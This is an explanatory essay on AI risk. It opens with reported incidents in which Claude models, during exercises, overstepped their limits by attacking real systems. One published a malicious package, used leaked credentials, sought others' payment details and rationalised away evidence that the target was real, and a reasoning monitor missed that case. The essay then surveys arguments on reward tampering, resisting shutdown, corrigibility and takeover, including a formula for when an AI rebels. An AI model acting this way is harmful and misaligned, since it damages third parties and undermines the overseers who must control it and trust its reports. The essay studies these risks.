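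In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It recognised this but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. The fourth case, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

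In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it considered that description too generous. It now blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model usually still attacked, and stopped only when they gave it unmistakable proof. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

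Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide what had happened. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. In later questioning, however, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which slightly qualifies the finding about concealment. Anthropic was also judging its own models, although METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to the company's records and staff.

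The incident with Mythos 5 resembles, on a small scale, what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. To upload its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. A greedy person might do the same, but the model stopped looking for money once it found a free email service that worked, because it had sought money only to complete the exercise.

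Biased reasoning has a closer human parallel, since people also persuade themselves that what they want to do is harmless. Mythos 5 could have picked up the habit from human text, or training could have rewarded it indirectly. Anthropic looked for a cause but found no single one. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as that training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly encourage them.

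In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, always after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the original incidents. One monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's insistence that nothing was real.

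## What follows for the fear of unfriendly AI

Claude Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database during an exercise and, as far as Anthropic could tell, had no aim beyond finishing the exercise. The incident is a small reason to doubt claim C, which holds that unfriendly AI is no worry if superintelligence does not require human-like or animal-like goals or a decoded brain. How much worry remains depends on the AI's motives. They could resemble a person's, an animal's or neither, or the AI could have hardly any motives of its own. A real system might combine several of these. Each leads to harm in a different way, and people who fear one sometimes recommend another as the solution.

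### Motives like a person's

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-like motives, which may seem the safest because most people manage to live together, could be disastrous in an AI. An AI that learns by imitating people is imitating agents who pursue their own interests and sometimes deceive one another. It could far exceed human ability while keeping ordinary human motives, because it can run many copies of itself that can exchange information much faster than people can talk. Such an AI would be dangerous even if its self-preservation instinct and moral flaws were no worse than an ordinary person's.

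People keep agreements partly because neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two nuclear-armed countries, for example, have a reason to keep the peace if each can destroy the other. Bengio and colleagues expect no such balance between people and superintelligent agents. They observe that when one human group has been much more powerful than another, the weaker group has generally fared badly.

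People also resist correction. In a December 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, pointed out that humans don't let others shut them down and don't like brainwashing. Developers want to be able to switch an AI off and retrain it to change its values. Carlsmith also said that an AI's situation would be very abnormal for a human, and that some useful safety measures would be unethical if applied to people. An AI with a human-like character might react to those measures as a person would.

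Even admirable human values could be dangerous in an all-powerful ruler. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want above all to prevent suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with happy beings, while negative utilitarians might end all life to prevent suffering. Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to different cities. If pursuing slightly wrong values hard enough always leads to disaster, then most people are unfit to rule by one another's standards.

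Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do much better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. He also notes that humans resist death and brainwashing without trying to kill everybody else. This is a good reply to the fear of extinction if the AI faithfully imitates an ordinary person, because it would then want humanity to survive. It is a weaker reply to the fear of tyranny. The experiments with insecure code also suggest that a small mistake in training can lead an AI to imitate a villain instead. Human-like motives therefore make an AI less likely to be indifferent to people and more likely to resent their control.

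### Motives like an animal's

The coffee robot has no reason to stay on after it has delivered the coffee. An AI that feared its own end as an animal does would resist shutdown whether or not it had work to do. Bengio and colleagues argue that the surest way for such an AI to protect itself would be to stop depending on people and then make sure they could never disable it. Somebody might create one with good intentions, to have a more lifelike companion. Others might do it because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity.

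Training by reward could also produce something like an appetite. Bengio and colleagues compare it to raising a bear cub, which learns tricks because its trainer gives it a fish for each one. The adult grizzly discovers that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hands, so it no longer has a reason to perform. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. If the AI wanted that number to be high, it could do better by changing the number than by doing its work. It would then need to stop people from changing the number back or switching off the computer, so it would do best to behave well until it was strong enough to stop them.

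The bear story depends on the AI wanting the reward itself, but Alexander Turner points out that reward alters a network without necessarily becoming its goal. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models tampered weakly with their reward, but the experimenters had set up situations that made tampering possible. The results show that a model can tamper with its reward, but not that models generally want reward.

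Defenders of claim C make their strongest case when they argue that AI need not have animal-like motives. Developers can try to leave these motives out, as LeCun expects, or select against them, as breeders did with dogs. Success would remove one source of danger, but it would not ensure that the remaining motives were good for people.

### Motives like nobody's

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the absence of human motives is the danger. Carlsmith reconstructs the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* roughly as follows:

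1. Training by anything like current methods gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour.
2. The world that such an AI would most like contains almost nothing that people value, and has no place for people.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence by such methods, it will take over and make a world that is worthless by human standards.

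The argument applies only if somebody builds the superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", a condition that Ethics Unwrapped, a site at the University of Texas, quotes from the book.

Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 1 with the history of human appetites. Evolution gave people a taste for food that supplied energy. An alien who knew this might predict that people would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would probably not think of ice cream. The moral, as the blog post *And it was surprisingly good* explains, is that knowing how an AI was trained does not tell you what it will want. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the goals of being helpful and of getting people to press the thumbs-up button fit the same training data equally well. They guess that a superintelligence would pass through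 a stage of shallow drives, a little like a squirrel's, and keep a messy set of goals from it.

To illustrate premise 2, they imagine an AI with 200 wants. It likes a kind of symmetry that no human would recognise, and it likes computer code that uses memory elegantly, because such code once helped with some other goal. It combines all its wants into a score and does whatever scores highest. None of the 200 wants needs to involve people. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another supplement, argues that people would not survive as a means either, because humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. The book adds that at least one of so many wants is likely to be open-ended, so the AI could always use a little more matter and energy.

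Describing how pleasant better goals are could not persuade such an AI to adopt them, because it would judge them by the goals it already has, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser would. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes and turns down happiness because it would mean fewer cubes. Another of their AIs wants tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then uses the remaining galaxies to make the best one repeatedly. It would not care that a human would find this boring, though it would know this.

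Premise 2 requires the AI to have almost no concern for people. If one of the 200 wants were a mild preference that humans should live, an AI with a galaxy at its disposal could satisfy it by leaving the Earth alone, and would give up very little. Yudkowsky and Soares think even that much concern is unlikely. This premise is the most doubtful part of the argument because language models learn from text full of concern for people, though nobody knows whether any concern they pick up would survive much more training on reward.

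### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith published his reply, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He calls motives "human-like" if they consist of human concepts. By this definition, a machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have human-like motives if it meant by "paperclip" what people mean.

Carlsmith first questions premise 1. Evolution could not make early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Pretraining gives a network concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape its motives, so its motives can be based on those concepts. The network might still understand honesty without caring about it, but fairly simple training has produced assistants that mostly behave well, even in situations somewhat unlike their training. Carlsmith complains that some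 people treated the strange behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that AI is hard to make safe, but do not treat the rarity of similar behaviour since then as evidence that it is easier.

He also observes that misbehaving models have had recognisable aims, such as finishing a task, protecting values they got from training or staying in operation. He knew of no model that had reasoned that it was an alien, that it preferred a world humans would find worthless and that it should therefore seize power. The break-ins Anthropic described in 2026 fit this pattern.

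Carlsmith nevertheless finds premise 1 plausible. In his talk, he read out a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The reasoning kept returning to phrases such as "they parted disclaimed marinade". He thought it reasonable to take this as a hint of an alien mind, though he was unsure how to interpret it.

Carlsmith's main reply therefore grants that the drives are strange. He sees the book's argument as a new version of an older one, that an AI's values must be exactly right because the determined pursuit of slightly wrong values ends in a worthless world. He accepts this for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, which people would trust to run the universe without correction. But even a sovereign with perfect values would take over, by the usual reasoning that power is a means to other goals. Developers need a corrigible AI rather than a sovereign. A corrigible AI follows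 instructions and rejects rogue actions such as resisting shutdown, and it can do this without sharing all human ends.

The rejection has to apply to actions, not results. An honest person refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later, whereas someone trying to minimise lies would tell the one lie. Similarly, a corrigible AI would accept shutdown today even if that meant fewer instructions followed next year. It could still work towards distant results, for example by running a business lawfully for ten years, but it would do so because someone had instructed it to.

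Carlsmith lists four things that determine whether an AI goes rogue: how much it wants what power would bring, how satisfied it is with its best obedient option, how averse it is to rogue behaviour and how much it minds failing. A simplified formula can combine them:

value of an attempt = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *S* and *F* are the values the AI places on success and failure, and *I* is its aversion to the attempt. In an invented example, *S* is 100, *F* is 0, *I* is 10, and obedience is worth 60. With an even chance of success, an attempt is worth 40, so the AI obeys. If success is 95 per cent likely, the attempt is worth 85, so the AI rebels. If its aversion is 50 instead of 10, the same attempt is worth only 45, so the AI obeys.

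Yudkowsky and Soares assume in effect that *p* is close to 1 and *I* is small, so any use for the world's resources is enough. Carlsmith thinks these assumptions are least likely to hold for AIs of intermediate ability, which people could use to help make later ones safe. He also cares less than they do about whether a goal is strange, because a wish to end all disease can make *S* large just as a wish for titanium cubes can.

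Carlsmith compares a strange but reliable AI to an image classifier. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, though no person would be fooled. The classifier evidently doesn't see as people do, yet it correctly labels most new pictures of cats. An AI with strange motives might be similarly reliable at picking actions that fit its instructions. Carlsmith imagines one that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but departs from it in some odd cases. Two people, Bob and Sally, would also disagree about honesty in odd cases, but that alone is no reason to expect Bob to cheat where Sally would not. Strange motives imply strange behaviour somewhere, but not necessarily in the situations that matter or in the form of a grab for power. Writers on AI risk have argued that value is fragile, but Carlsmith has seen no comparable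 argument that corrigibility is.

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk pointed out a weakness in the analogy. A classifier only labels the pictures it is given, but an agent searches through possible plans, and a thorough search is likely to find the odd cases where schmonesty and honesty differ. Carlsmith answered that a prohibition works as a filter. The agent discards dishonest plans rather than looking for the most honest plan imaginable, so it may not push the concept to extremes. But he agreed that an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to search for a way around the filter. If it is forbidden to lie, it may find a way to take power without lying. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar on a small scale when it explained away the evidence that its target was real.

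Carlsmith makes several other concessions:

- Strange drives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and they are one way in which an AI could come to fake good behaviour during training.
- A prohibition can carry too little weight, so that the AI breaks it when enough is at stake, or too much, so that the AI becomes obsessed with never breaking it and is of little use.
- Some AIs will need distant goals because people want them to do long projects, and those AIs will have some reason to seek power.
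- Advanced minds may have a strong tendency to want to go their own way instead of serving somebody else.

A reader of the essay added that people follow rules largely because they take pride in being the kind of person who does. In this reader's view, training on tasks might give an AI the rule without the pride, so that it follows the rule superficially but cares about results. Byrnes's approval reward is an attempt to supply that pride.

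Much also depends on how suddenly AI improves. Carlsmith wants developers to make an AI more capable only while it has no chance to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. In his talk, he compared this to getting to know somebody well before giving them an important job, rather than giving them an intelligence-enhancing drug on the first day. If AI improved itself very fast, developers might have no time for these tests.

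Carlsmith shows that strange drives alone do not doom anyone, so the book's conclusion is no longer nearly certain. He does not defend claim C. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligences with strange drives to refuse power. He wants people to use earlier AIs to find an alternative as quickly as possible.

### Hardly any motives of its own

Yoshua Bengio would rather build an AI that does not want anything, which he and his colleagues call a Scientist AI in a 2025 paper. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could predict what a burglar will do without wanting to steal. The researchers propose using it to speed up research, to check actions before AI agents take them, and to study how to build more intelligent AI safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*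 (2025) calls the proposal a bet on architecture, because greater ability would go into better explanations instead of open-ended action.

An ordinary language model will not do, because it learns to continue text as people would. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how a different kind of training might work:

1. Software relabels the data. A sentence that asserts something becomes a record that a certain author asserted it on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and similar material count as facts.
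2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given all the data. When an author has asserted something, the truth of the assertion is one possible explanation for it.
3. Nothing in training depends on what the Predictor's answers bring about in the world, so training never favours a version because its answers had welcome effects.
4. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates whether the answer would cause specified harms, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

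The relabelling is meant to keep the Predictor from inheriting human motives. A story in which a robot begs for its life would teach the Predictor that somebody wrote such a story, without teaching it to beg.

The test in the last step compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent:

log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it stays silent > α

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 per cent if the system stays silent and 5 per cent if it answers. Answering multiplies the odds by about 5.2, and the natural logarithm of 5.2 is about 1.65. If the operators have set α at 1, the system withholds the answer.

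Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause a given harm even with this check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, so any reassurance from the inequality depends on two expectations. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a disaster would require the Predictor to give many false reassurances that were consistent with each other, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They expect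 *C* to be small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences.

The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues state what the relabelling software must achieve but do not supply a finished program. They admit that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and their result does not cover honest mistakes or misuse. The 2025 paper describes how easily a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. The user would choose the goal, which might be to build a weapon.

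Of the four kinds of AI, this one comes closest to making claim C true. It would have no fear, no ambition and no goal such as making cubes. But lacking human-like and animal-like motives would not be enough to make it safe. Its makers would have to keep goals of every kind out of it and keep other people from adding them. They would also have to compete with companies that sell agents, which customers want because agents get things done.

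### Whether "not automatically nice" is a reason for fear

In March 2016, on the blog EconLog, the economist Bryan Caplan answered an earlier statement of Yudkowsky's case. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and that an AI could hurt people without hating them. But he called the lack of automatic niceness a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature, group or species, including humanity, is automatically nice. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible only because many governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, which he thought no more frightening than existing un-nice governments. He was a little less worried about AIs taking a greater role in nuclear politics because human error and passion had played such a large part in it.

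Caplan is right that "Nothing guarantees that it will be safe" does not imply "it will probably be dangerous", and Carlsmith makes much the same complaint about arguments from imperfect values. In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter. But Caplan had also accepted that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and deceive its programmers. One reader replied that dangerous AIs would then be easy to make by accident, even without a malevolent government. Another questioned the comparison with people, who are mostly nice to those around them because they depend on one another, while a superintelligence might not depend on anyone.

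Caplan was calm because he saw no reason to expect AI to become much cleverer than its owners suddenly, and he thought an un-nice machine no cleverer than its owners would be only a nuisance. He wrote that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities well before the ten years were up, and before the end of 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This progress makes Caplan's doubt harder to defend, although it came over a decade rather than in the sudden leap that Yudkowsky described.

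Another commenter gave each of the four steps in Yudkowsky's case at most a 50 per cent chance, multiplied them to get about 6 per cent, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given the ones before it. Even then, few people would board an aircraft with a 6 per cent chance of crashing, and here the 6 per cent is the chance that everyone dies. The commenter's own estimate also satisfies Caplan's stronger premise, which requires only a non-trivial chance.

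### If claim A or claim B were true

Stross and Yudkowsky both believe that a machine can be highly capable without human motives. Stross concludes that such a machine will serve us, and Yudkowsky that it will have no reason to spare us. If superintelligence turned out to require human-like or animal-like goals, that would undermine both arguments. It would matter less to people who mainly worry about who controls AI or how quickly it arrives.

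| Position | If claim A were true, and superintelligence required human-like or animal-like goals | If claim B were true, and it required a decoded brain |
|---|---|---|
| Stross's serving machine | It could not become superintelligent, so his reassurance would fail | It would come later, and its makers could try to leave the drives out |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The AI would want some things that people recognise, and the danger would be that of an all-powerful person or animal | Current methods would stop short of superintelligence, and the warning would be less urgent |
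| Carlsmith | The AI would be easier to predict but might resist correction more, as people do | Engineers might understand the motives they were building, which is the change he hopes for |
| Bengio and colleagues | A Scientist AI could never become superintelligent, though it could still check the actions of weaker agents | They would need a way to copy what learns in the brain without copying what wants |
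| Caplan | Little would change, since he already compares AIs to un-nice governments | He would have another reason to expect slow progress |

Claim B would help mainly by giving people more time, because a team that had worked out how the brain works could still choose to build a ruthless machine.
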